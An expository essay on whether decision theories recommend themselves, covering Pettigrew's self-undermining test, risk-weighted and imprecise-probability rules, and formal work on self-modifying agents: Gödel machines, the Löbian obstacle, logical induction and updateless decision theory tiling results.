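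Critics often try to get around this circle by describing a short series of choices that a theory handles badly. Pettigrew gives an example for Maximin. An agent chooses between 1 for sure and a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. She then chooses between 1 for sure and a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Maximin tells her to take the 1 both times, which gives her 2, although the two bets together would have given her 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew doesn't think this refutes Maximin, because a theory that handles some choices badly may make up for it on others. We would have to weigh all the choices to find out whether it does, which brings back the circle.

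In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) use the theory being tested to compare ways of choosing. If a theory ranks another way of choosing above its own, it fails by a standard that its supporters accept. Pettigrew and his co-authors call such a theory self-undermining and claim that it can't be correct.

The philosopher David Lewis had applied the same test to methods of learning from evidence in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He called a method immodest if someone using it to estimate accuracy would find it at least as accurate as any rival. He thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind, since anyone who trusted such a method's estimates ought to switch to a rival with a higher one. In his 2023 draft of the argument, Pettigrew credits the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 work on the value of free evidence as the main inspiration, and its references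 include a 1982 article on causal decision theory by Brian Skyrms.

### The meta decision problem

Suppose an agent doesn't yet know which decision problem she will face. She may be leaving instructions for a stockbroker or, if she is a program, choosing the procedure she will use tomorrow. Her options are "picking strategies". A picking strategy s selects one option, s(D), from every decision problem D that she might face. Pettigrew's draft calls the choice among such strategies the meta decision problem. To score a strategy, she needs:

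- p(w), the probability of each state of the world w;
- μ(D), the probability that she will face problem D (the function μ is called a measure over problems);
- U(s(D), w), the utility in state w of the option that the strategy picks from D.

A strategy therefore has the same value as the options it picks. In the simplest case, she learns nothing about the state of the world from the problem she faces, so the probability of facing D in state w is μ(D) × p(w).

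Pettigrew (2025, *Lecture 4*) calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that follows it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids only some of them. Someone who holds a strongly self-undermining theory wouldn't want anyone who shares it to choose on her behalf.

The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* gives a small example in which a fair coin determines the state of the world and the agent is equally likely to face either of two problems.

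| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Problem 1, option B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Problem 2, option C | 4 | 19 | 11.5 |
| Problem 2, option D | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Expected utility theory picks B in Problem 1 and C in Problem 2. Before the agent knows which problem she will face, that strategy has an expected utility of (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 11.5) = 8.25. The other three strategies have expected utilities of 8, 6.5 and 6.25, so expected utility theory recommends itself here.

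### Why expected utility theory passes

The same thing happens for every measure over problems, and the proof is short:

1. The expected utility of a strategy s is the sum, over all problems D, of μ(D) × [the sum, over all states w, of p(w) × U(s(D), w)].
2. The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the option that s picks from D.
3. A strategy that follows expected utility theory makes that part as large as possible in every problem.
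4. No μ(D) is negative, so the strategy also makes the total as large as possible.

If there are infinitely many possible problems, an integral replaces the outer sum. A strategy that departs from expected utility theory in problems whose combined probability is positive has a strictly lower total, so choosing it violates expected utility theory.

Pettigrew and colleagues show that the result also holds when facing a decision problem D gives the agent information about the world, for example when a bookmaker offers a bet because he knows something. The agent then uses the probability of each state given that she faces D.

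### Theories that are sensitive to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each further gain in utility, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

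With r(x) = x², option A in the example above is worth 3 + (0.25 × 3) = 3.75 and option B is worth 3.5, while C is worth 7.75 and D is worth 7.5. The agent would therefore pick A or C, depending on the problem. Before she knows which problem she will face, that strategy gives her an equal chance of 3, 4, 6 or 19, which is worth

3 + (9/16 × 1) + (4/16 × 2) + (1/16 × 13) = 4.875.

Picking B and D instead gives her an equal chance of 2, 7, 8 or 9, which is worth 5.125. So she would rather have a broker who does the opposite of what she would do in both problems. The proof for expected utility doesn't apply here because a strategy's risk-weighted value is not an average of its values in the separate problems. The weight of each outcome depends on its rank among all the outcomes.

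Risk-weighted theory appeals to people largely because it permits a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. One of 100 tickets determines the payout:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. Expected utility theory rules this out because the 89 tickets add the same amount to both options in each pair, and the pairs are otherwise identical.

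Pettigrew and colleagues use these preferences to show that any theory that permits them fails the test for some measure, given modest assumptions. Suppose the agent has an 11% chance of being offered two stocks. Safe pays £1m, and Risky pays £5m unless a company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. She thinks the chance of that is 1 in 11. If she isn't offered the stocks, she receives a fixed sum. When the fixed sum is £1m, telling her broker which stock to buy amounts to choosing between 1A and 1B, so she tells him to buy Safe. When it is £0, she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she tells him to buy Risky. But if she is offered the stocks herself, the fixed sum is irrelevant to her choice. That choice conflicts with her £1m instructions if she would buy Risky, and with her £0 instructions if she would buy Safe. If she would be indifferent, adding £1 to Risky's payouts breaks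 the tie and restores the conflict.

The 11% was chosen to create a problem. In a draft, Pettigrew considers an agent whose uncertainty is spread more widely. She will face a choice between two options whose utilities depend on which of two states is actual. Each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she gives one state a probability of 0.3. Her risk function is r(x) = xᵐ, where m = 1 makes her risk-neutral and higher values make her more cautious.

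| The agent's exponent | Exponents she ranks above her own |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | from 0.5 to about 1.1 |
| 0.7 | from 0.7 to about 1.03 |
| 1 | none |
| 1.5 | from about 1.05 to 1.5 |
| 2 | from about 1.2 to 2 |

The cautious agents prefer to be less cautious, but they don't prefer to give up caution entirely. The 2025 paper reports failures of risk-weighted theory for exponents from 0.5 to 2 (apart from 1), for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and for 25 distributions of the utilities. It has no general theorem about which measures cause the theory to fail.

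### A bet at an unknown price

A simpler, invented example shows how large the conflict can be. A bet pays 1 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The agent will learn the bet's price t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then decide whether to buy. With r(x) = x², buying is worth −t + (0.25 × 1), so she buys whenever the price is below 0.25.

Now suppose that she has to fix her strategy before she hears the price, and considers buying whenever it is below some cut-off k. Her worst possible result is close to −k. Each further bit of utility counts in proportion to the squared probability of exceeding that level:

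- the range from −k to 0 adds k − k²/2 + k³/12;
- the range from 0 to 1 − k, where the probability is always k/2, adds (1 − k) × k²/4;
- the range from 1 − k to 1 adds k³/12.

Adding these to the initial −k gives a score of −k²/4 − k³/12. This is negative for any cut-off above 0, so she would rather never buy. Strategies without a single cut-off do no better, because for any given chance of buying, she does best by buying at the lowest prices.

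| Cut-off | Risk-weighted score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.017 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | −0.073 | 0.125 |

The agent would therefore tell a broker to refuse the bet even at a price of 0.01, although she would value it at 0.24 if offered it at that price. Squaring gives small chances of winning very little weight. With a cut-off of 0.25, she has a 1/8 chance of buying and winning, weighted at 1/64, and a 1/8 chance of buying and losing, weighted at 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. A loss then counts fifteen times as much as a win, compared with only three times as much once she has been offered the bet.

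A cut-off of k has expected utility k/2 − k²/2, which is highest at k = 0.5. An agent who maximises expected utility buys exactly when the price she hears is below 0.5, so she has no reason to instruct the broker differently.

### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability for each state. They represent her opinion by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 40% to 60%, and have proposed several rules for choosing on that basis. Pettigrew tested six of these rules in a draft and found that only the midpoint rule always recommended itself. Under this rule, an agent whose range is 40% to 60% maximises expected utility as if her probability were 50%. The rule recommends itself because it is a version of expected utility theory, which is also why it is unpopular with those who want imprecision to affect what agents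 choose.

The published paper's verdict is milder than the draft's. According to Pettigrew and colleagues, the popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often forbid some of the strategies that follow them. The draft's argument relied on an agent using an arbitrary tie-breaker when its rule leaves two options open. The published paper instead treats each way of choosing between them as a separate strategy, and the rule permits some of those strategies.

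Γ-Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, still fails badly. The paper's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The agent is equally likely to face either of two choices about the next ball:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

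Γ-Maximin picks 1E over 1F, because 1F is worth only £1 if there are no black balls. It picks 2F over 2E for a similar reason. Whatever colour comes up, picking 1E and 2F gives an average of £5 over the two choices, while picking 1F and 2E gives £6. So when Γ-Maximin is applied to the choice between strategies, it forbids picking 1E and 2F, which is the only strategy that follows Γ-Maximin in each separate choice.

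E-admissibility, a more popular rule, permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. In an example adapted from another in the paper, the agent's set contains only two probabilities of rain, 40% and 60%. She will be offered one of two bets, with an equal chance of each. One pays £20 if it stays dry and the other pays £20 if it rains, and she can take £10 for sure instead of the bet she is offered. If the probability of rain is 40%, the bet on dry weather is worth £12 and the bet on rain £8. If it is 60%, these values are reversed. E-admissibility therefore lets her accept or refuse either bet.

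As strategies, however, accepting both bets, refusing both and tossing a coin each time are each worth £10 on average by either probability. If she used the 40% figure throughout, she would accept only the bet on dry weather, which is worth £11 on average by that figure. Using the 60% figure throughout is likewise worth £11 on average by that figure. So under E-admissibility she may not use any of the three strategies worth £10, and must adopt one of her probabilities and stick to it.

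Maximality rejects an option only if every probability in the set favours the same alternative, so it allows all the strategies in the rain example. But if the agent has precise probabilities over a wide enough range of problems, maximality too permits only strategies that maximise expected utility for some probability. An agent who follows either rule can then behave much like someone who picked a precise probability when the evidence allowed several.

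### How much failure and success show

A self-undermining theory forbids choosing as it recommends. If such a theory were correct, following the correct account of rational choice would be irrational, which Pettigrew and colleagues find absurd. They set aside cases where the theory is too burdensome or too difficult to follow, and cases like the robbery, where becoming irrational changes how other people behave. In the bet at an unknown price, nobody reacts to the agent's strategy and her utilities stay the same, but she would still pay to stop herself from choosing as her theory recommends. Even if this refutes her theory, it doesn't prove that the theory she would rather follow is correct.

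Passing is much weaker evidence. Lewis wrote that immodesty "is too easy to come by". A theory that permits everything passes, because it also permits itself. Maximin passes too, because every strategy has the same worst case, a problem in which all the agent's options pay the minimum. Yet maximin requires her to take £1 for sure over a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. Lewis found a similar problem in a family of inductive methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under certain assumptions exactly one member of the family was immodest, but sometimes it was the one that projects the observed frequency, so that after a single black ball it predicts that all the rest will be black. Lewis thought this unreasonable and suggested reconsidering the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. Spielman's *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* explains that this measure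 was the average squared error.

The measure over problems can matter just as much. An agent with r(x) = x² prefers to be less cautious when utilities are spread evenly over two-option problems, but more cautious when she faces the bet at an unknown price. If she is certain which problem she will face, her theory always passes. It can even pass when one of the possible sequences would exploit her. In Pettigrew's lecture, an agent with r(x) = x³ is offered two bets on a tennis match, each paying 2 or −1 with equal probability, and declines both. Half the time the bets are on different players, and accepting both would have earned her 1 for sure. The other half of the time, both are on the same player. She can't tell in advance which sequence she is in, so her best alternative to declining everything is to accept the first bet and then accept the second only if it is on the other player. She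 scores this at about −0.14, compared with 0 for declining everything, so by her own standard she is right to decline both bets even though this leaves her open to exploitation.

An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself needs to know what its theory recommends given the problems it expects. A conflict that arises only under some other measure of how likely each problem is gives it no reason to change. This holds even if, as a critic could reply, one conflict is enough to show that a theory is inconsistent, however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. Many philosophers use this reply to defend arguments about bookmakers who could exploit an agent but will probably never meet her. Where the agent's expectations should come from is a separate question.

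The proof for expected utility theory also assumes that the choice of strategy does not affect the probabilities. It uses the same p and μ for every strategy, so the best picks in the separate problems add up to the best strategy. If others can read the agent's procedure, the best picks may not add up in this way. For example, a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem ranks a one-boxing procedure above its own until the prediction is made. Pettigrew's draft left open whether the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory pass, and the lecture raises the worry that every theory designed for such cases undermines itself. The 2025 paper suggests requiring theories to pass only when the choice of strategy has no causal or evidential effect on which problems arise or how much the options are worth. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes cases like Gauthier's, in which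 an agent rewrites itself so that others will treat it differently.

### What defenders of the rival theories can say

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion are among the main reasons to doubt that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. The test doesn't remove those reasons, so it matters whether the rival theories can be defended against it.

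Defenders of these theories could say that the theories apply only to ordinary choices, not to choices among strategies. This looks arbitrary, because the Allais example shows that instructing the broker amounts to an ordinary gamble with the same probabilities and payouts.

A better reply is that the agent should use her theory once, to choose a strategy, and then stick to it. This is resolute choice, which Verbeek's three-lottery example illustrated. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) concludes that there is no theoretical or practical reason to confine decision aids to expected utility. A resolute agent avoids the conflict between plan and choice, but her choices depend on when she made her plan. In the bet at an unknown price, she refuses to pay 0.01 if she planned before knowing anything about the price. If she had first learned that the price would be below 0.1,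 she would have planned to buy, because buying at every price would have scored about 0.19.

She could also change her probabilities when she learns which problem she faces, so that her theory then recommends what she had planned. If she learned that the price was 0.01, she would have to lower her probability of winning from 50% to below 10%, although the price is no evidence about the bet. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that she could do this but consider it hard to accept.

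Defenders of E-admissibility have an easier task, because they can accept that coordinating one's choices across possible problems has value, and that this is a reason to reject some strategies but not any single option. The agent may still regard the two options in the rain example as incomparable, which nobody with a precise probability would do.

The dispute over risk is ultimately about Independence, the principle that an agent who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when each is only a possible result of the same lottery. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, given mild background assumptions, any theory that violates this principle undermines itself for some measure. A defender of such a theory can answer that someone who cares about the whole spread of possible outcomes should expect her preferences to change when the spread does, and that the broker's instructions involve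 a wider spread than the choice itself. I see no contradiction in this answer, but it is uncomfortable for an agent that can edit itself. In the uniform case with exponent 2, the agent would adopt a lower exponent, and its successor might well do the same, until little of its original attitude to risk was left.

### Approving oneself and approving only oneself

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor that decides as it does. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it would approve only successors that decide as it does in that respect. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, illustrates the difference. Suppose the level is 10, and the satisficer expects 11 if it stays as it is and 15 if it becomes a maximiser. It approves of both, so it is consistent but not stable. If it happens to become a maximiser, it will not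 change back, since that would lower its expected utility by 4.

Maximin similarly permits an agent to switch to almost anything when every strategy has the same worst case. But under the assumptions of the proof, an expected utility maximiser approves only successors whose choices maximise expected utility by its own probabilities and utilities, at least in the problems it might face.

This selectiveness also preserves mistakes. Suppose two agents can buy the bet at an unknown price, and one gives it a 20% chance of paying out while the other gives it 80%. Each buys whenever the price is below its own probability. An agent with probability p expects a successor with probability q to earn pq − q²/2, which is highest when q equals p, so each agent prefers a successor that shares its probability, even if that probability is wrong.

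| | Successor with 20% | Successor with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| As the 20% agent scores it | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| As the 80% agent scores it | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Each agent would give up as much as 0.18 to avoid becoming the other. Both pass the test, even though at most one of them can have the right probability.

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky uses that term for any property that can vary between agents while each agent prefers to keep its own version. His main example is goals, which agents tend to preserve for the reason Omohundro gave. He thinks priors and some decision theories behave the same way, and says UDT and Son of CDT both seem reflectively consistent. We can expect an agent that improves itself to notice that it plays poker badly or misunderstands physics, because those faults interfere with its goals. It has no such reason to replace its prior or its decision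 theory if both look fine by their own standards.

The two bettors may still come to agree after watching enough similar bets, because an agent with a prior approves of successors that have updated that prior on what they observed. But the prior also determines how much each observation counts, so some faults might survive. Yudkowsky's example is a willingness to hand over money to anyone who promises a vast enough reward, however unlikely the promise is to be true. An agent whose prior makes such offers look worthwhile would judge a successor that refused them to be worse, so it would have no reason to build one.

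## Trusting a procedure whose choices cannot be predicted

The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself assumes that the agent knows what each strategy would choose in every problem. An agent rarely knows this about its successor, and if it did, it would have little use for the successor. Similarly, a person uses a calculator to multiply 4,729 by 8,316 because she doesn't already know the answer. She can't check the answer in advance, but she can trust it if she knows that the calculator multiplies correctly.

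Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ask for the same kind of trust between an agent and its successor. According to their "Vingean principle", which takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge, a theory of self-modification must allow for successors whose choices the agent can't predict. The agent then has to judge a successor by its general properties, such as the rule it follows. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the hardest case, in which the later versions of an agent may be far more intelligent than the one that has to approve them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began.)

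Research has focused mostly on two general properties: that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that it maximises expected utility.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, is the best-known design that relies on proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as starting with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The second program looks for new code together with a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to that code at a given time has higher expected utility than leaving the present code running.

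While the machine runs its present code, it also keeps searching for better code. In an invented example, suppose the machine earns 1 unit an hour, has 100 hours left, and finds a rewrite that would earn 1.5 units an hour but delete the searcher. Suppose its axioms also imply that the searcher, if kept, would find a rewrite that would earn 2 units an hour after another 10 hours.

| | Switch now | Keep searching |
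|---|---|---|
| 100 hours left | 100 × 1.5 = 150 | (10 × 1) + (90 × 2) = 190 |
| 15 hours left | 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 | (10 × 1) + (5 × 2) = 20 |

With 100 hours left, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching, but with 15 hours left it switches if it can find the proof in time. It would also switch with 100 hours left if the new code kept the searcher and the search still took 10 hours, because the machine would then earn 195.

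Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any rewrite a Gödel machine makes is better than waiting for its searcher to produce another one, so the machine doesn't simply accept the first improvement it finds. A better program may still exist, but the searcher might never find it or might find it too late.

The proof depends on a utility function and axioms that the designers give the machine at the start. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the resources each operation uses, the events that count as rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they include the claim that a sensor never fails, and it does fail, the machine may correctly derive the value of a rewrite from its axioms and still ruin itself.

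The machine doesn't have to calculate the two utilities exactly, only show which is higher. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes. But the machine will miss many improvements because it can't prove that they are improvements. Whatever axioms it uses, some of these proofs don't exist, and others would take too long to find. The initial searcher gives each method of generating proofs a fixed share of its time. If the right method gets a millionth of the time, the search may take about a million times as long as that method would take alone. The standard theory of algorithms treats this slowdown as only a constant factor, but the search could easily take longer than the machine's lifetime.

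Schmidhuber says these limits shouldn't worry us, because where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems hasty, since people constantly accept changes on evidence well short of proof, and they are often right to do so.

He also points out that a proof of the target theorem for a rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to, since their effects are part of the first rewrite's expected utility. This makes the proof a strong guarantee, but also much harder to find if the new code will act on its own proofs.

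### The Löbian obstacle

Imagine a program that controls the gates of a dam and acts only if it has proved from its axioms that the act is safe for the town downstream. It is considering a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't predict which gates the successor will open, but it knows that the successor will prove each act safe before taking it.

This looks like an ideal candidate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the program nevertheless can't approve it by the obvious argument:

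1. The program will install the successor only if it can prove that the successor's acts will be safe.
2. It doesn't know what those acts will be. It knows only that, for each of them, there will be a proof from the shared axioms that the act is safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every possible act, that *if* there is a proof from its axioms that the act is safe, then the act is safe.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic that prove "if there is a proof of this claim, then the claim is true" also prove the claim itself.
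5. So the program can prove that every possible act is safe, including opening all the gates during a storm.
6. Its axioms also imply that opening all the gates during a storm is not safe, so they are inconsistent.

A program with consistent axioms therefore can't complete step 3. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem sounds odd because "what I can prove is true" seems like something any sensible reasoner should accept. It follows from Kurt Gödel's more familiar result that consistent axioms which include basic arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove "if there is a proof of the claim, then the claim is true", and add the claim's negation as a further axiom. The enlarged set then proves that the original axioms do not prove the claim. This is equivalent to the enlarged set being consistent, since adding a claim's negation leads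 to a contradiction exactly when the original axioms prove the claim. The enlarged set thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. The original axioms must therefore prove the claim.

The program can trust a successor with weaker axioms. Call the basic axioms level 0, and let each higher level add the assumption that whatever the level below proves is true. A program at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, and so on. The tenth successor is at level 0 and cannot approve another in this way. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it, whereas a self-improving agent should be able to prove more.

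Adding the missing trust as an axiom doesn't help. If the program at level 10 adds the assumption that level 10 is reliable, it moves to level 11, and Löb's theorem applies there too. If it instead adds an axiom that all its axioms, including this one, are consistent, Gödel's result implies that they are inconsistent.

In the dam case, the program cannot use the most natural argument for accepting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Some critics doubt that this matters in practice, because engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs even though logicians have shown that no method can settle every question about every program. But the obstacle is broader than a lack of proofs for a few safe rewrites. A more practical response is to let the agent change everything except one top layer, which then never needs to be approved again. That may be enough for many purposes, but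 any fault in the top layer will be permanent.

### A way round and its cost

Fallenstein proposed parametric polymorphism as a way around the obstacle. A simplified version works for the dam, where the goal is to keep the town dry at every moment. The program now takes an act only if it can prove from the basic axioms that, for every number n, level n proves the town will stay dry for n hours from that act. If it finds no such act, it leaves the gates alone, which we assume passes the same test.

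Installing a successor with the same rule can pass this test. Suppose that installation takes an hour and that the program can prove this hour to be safe. For a period of n + 1 hours, one can then reason at level n + 1 as follows:

1. The successor's first act will have passed the test, so the basic axioms prove that level n proves that the town will stay dry for n hours from that act.
2. At level n + 1, one may assume that whatever level n proves is true. Level n includes the basic axioms, so whatever they prove is true as well.
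3. So level n does prove that the town will stay dry for those n hours, and the town will stay dry for them.
4. Together with the hour of installation, that makes n + 1 hours.

This works for every n, and the program can prove this from the basic axioms. Since the successor has the same axioms and rule, it can approve its own successor in the same way, and the levels never run out.

However, the program proves only that each level proves the town will stay dry for a limited time. It never proves outright that the town will stay dry, so whoever relies on the program has to trust all of the infinitely many levels. The test also doesn't suit goals without a deadline. If the program's task is to repair the dam at some point, "the repair will be done within n hours" fails for n = 1 unless the program starts straight away. If the test requires only that the program can still do the repair later,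 the program may put it off forever. The program still can't use this argument to approve a successor with stronger axioms.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent that assigns probabilities can trust something without claiming to be certain of it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But ordinary probability theory assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and an agent that did would not need a better reasoner.

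*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method can be pictured as a market in which a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the claim. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. If a reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits that it had not yet calculated, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares, so a logical inductor must stop overpricing them.

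To trust its own future thinking, a reasoner needs more than a correct expectation of its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes this point about a property of logical inductors called "no expected net update", which means that a claim's price today approximately equals the price the reasoner expects it to have later. Suppose today's price is 50 cents, and the reasoner expects tomorrow's to be either 90 cents or 10 cents with equal probability. The average is 50 cents, so the property holds. But the reasoner might think that the claim is only 10% likely to be true if tomorrow's price is 90 cents, and 90% likely if it is 10 cents. It would then expect its confident later beliefs to be wrong.

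Logical inductors also have a property called self-trust, which rules this out. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a claim, given that its later price for the claim will be above some level, is at least about that level. Suppose it gives a 40% probability that tomorrow's price will be above 80 cents. It should then give a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% that the claim is true *and* tomorrow's price will be above 80 cents.

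A trader can profit if the reasoner violates this. Suppose the reasoner prices the combination at 20 cents instead of 32. The trader buys one share in the combination for 20 cents and sells four-fifths of a share in "tomorrow's price will be above 80 cents" for 0.8 × 40 = 32 cents. If tomorrow's price is lower, both holdings are worthless. If it is above 80 cents, he owes 80 cents, but his share in the combination is now worth as much as a share in the claim, which he can sell for more than 80 cents. Either way, he makes at least 12 cents.

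The example also shows why self-trust is guaranteed only in the limit. A trader who makes 12 cents on each of a hundred days has made $12, and a logical inductor may lose any finite amount. Self-trust has to hold more and more closely over time, but the theorem doesn't give a date by which the error must be small. Someone deciding this week whether to let a program rewrite itself can't tell from the theorem whether the program's trust in its later beliefs is already justified.

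Exact self-trust is impossible because some claims are about the reasoner's own probabilities. One example is the claim "tomorrow's probability for this claim will be below 50%". If the reasoner learned today that the probability would be 50% or more, it would know that the claim was false and give it a probability of 0, although exact self-trust would require at least 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the reasoner see its later probabilities only approximately. The probability of such a claim settles so close to 50% that the reasoner can't tell which side of 50% it will be on. A logical inductor's beliefs about its present probabilities are imprecise in the same way. If it gives a claim a probability of 35%, it becomes almost certain that this probability is between 30% and 40%, but this isn't guaranteed when the probability is extremely close to 30% or 40%.

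Self-trust also covers only what the same reasoner will believe after thinking longer. It doesn't establish whether an agent should trust a successor that uses a different method, or whether good beliefs will lead to good choices.

### A short proof for an agent that chooses everything at once

Demski and colleagues, who deal with choices, say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition applies both to a program judging its successor and to a person judging a program. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no wish to change them later, so that they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor.

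They prove their results, which they describe as mathematical sketches, for two versions of updateless decision theory. In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one response at a time, when it observes something, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its initial probabilities. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent that thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability r values green at $10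 × (1 − r) and red at $5 × r, so it presses red if r is more than two-thirds.

The tiling proof for UDT 1.1 takes only three steps:

1. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that behaves in the same way outwardly but contains no rewriting.
2. If the problem is fair, the two policies have the same expected utility.
3. So no policy that includes rewriting is better than every policy that doesn't, and a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

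The agent may still be indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might do so anyway. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in a single calculation and therefore never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict. That calculation is infeasible for any realistic agent. With two possible responses to each of 100 observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰.

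### Trusting choices that one has yet to make

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, because the agent leaves each choice until it has to make it. The simplest tiling theorem for it assumes that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, each response in that policy also looks at least as good by itself. This excludes cases like the red and green buttons, but it comes close to assuming that the agent already thinks its own choices are good. Demski and colleagues therefore replace it in their Theorem 3, which uses five assumptions:

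- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Making a rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving the same response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Some pair of a present act and a later act looks best. If the agent supposes only that its later act will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which act that is, it expects to do at least as well as it would with any pair it could name.
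- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will take the act that looks best, although it may not know which act that will be.

The proof compares a rewrite with the agent's other options. For example, a delivery program might be able to fix tomorrow's route today or leave the choice until tomorrow. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that fixing a route is worth no more than leaving it open and happening to choose the same one. That option can't be worth more than the best pair of an act today and a route tomorrow. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the program expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's route is whichever one belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, that is the route that will look best by itself, and by Knowledge of Decision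 Procedure, the program will take that route anyway. So fixing the route today is worth no more than the best thing the program could do today without fixing any route.

The program never needs to predict which route it will take. It relies only on a description of how it chooses, as the Vingean principle requires. This is an advance on the proof for UDT 1.1.

Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption because it rules out doubt about one's own later reasoning, which is one of the most sensible reasons for binding oneself. Suppose the program expects the coast road to be worth 10. It assigns a one in ten chance to tomorrow's calculation going wrong and sending it down a road worth 0, and otherwise expects to choose a road worth 10. It then values leaving the choice open at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it should give up as much as 1 to commit to the coast road today.

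Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent needs an estimate of its later choice as good as the one it would have if it knew that choice. The agent may also overestimate that choice. If the delivery program expects 12 from tomorrow's calculation but will get 9, it satisfies the assumption, refuses to fix the coast road, and does worse as a result. So the theorem describes when an agent will be content with its own procedure, but the agent may be content because it is overconfident.

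The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the problems of self-reference. Logical induction handles some of them, but nobody has yet combined it satisfactorily with UDT. A logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that judged its policies by them would be acting on nearly arbitrary opinions. The agent also needs probabilities for its own possible states of belief, but a sentence listing all its current probabilities would be much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Demski and colleagues sketch possible remedies, including a modification of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat, and conjecture that something like them will lead to a more realistic theorem.

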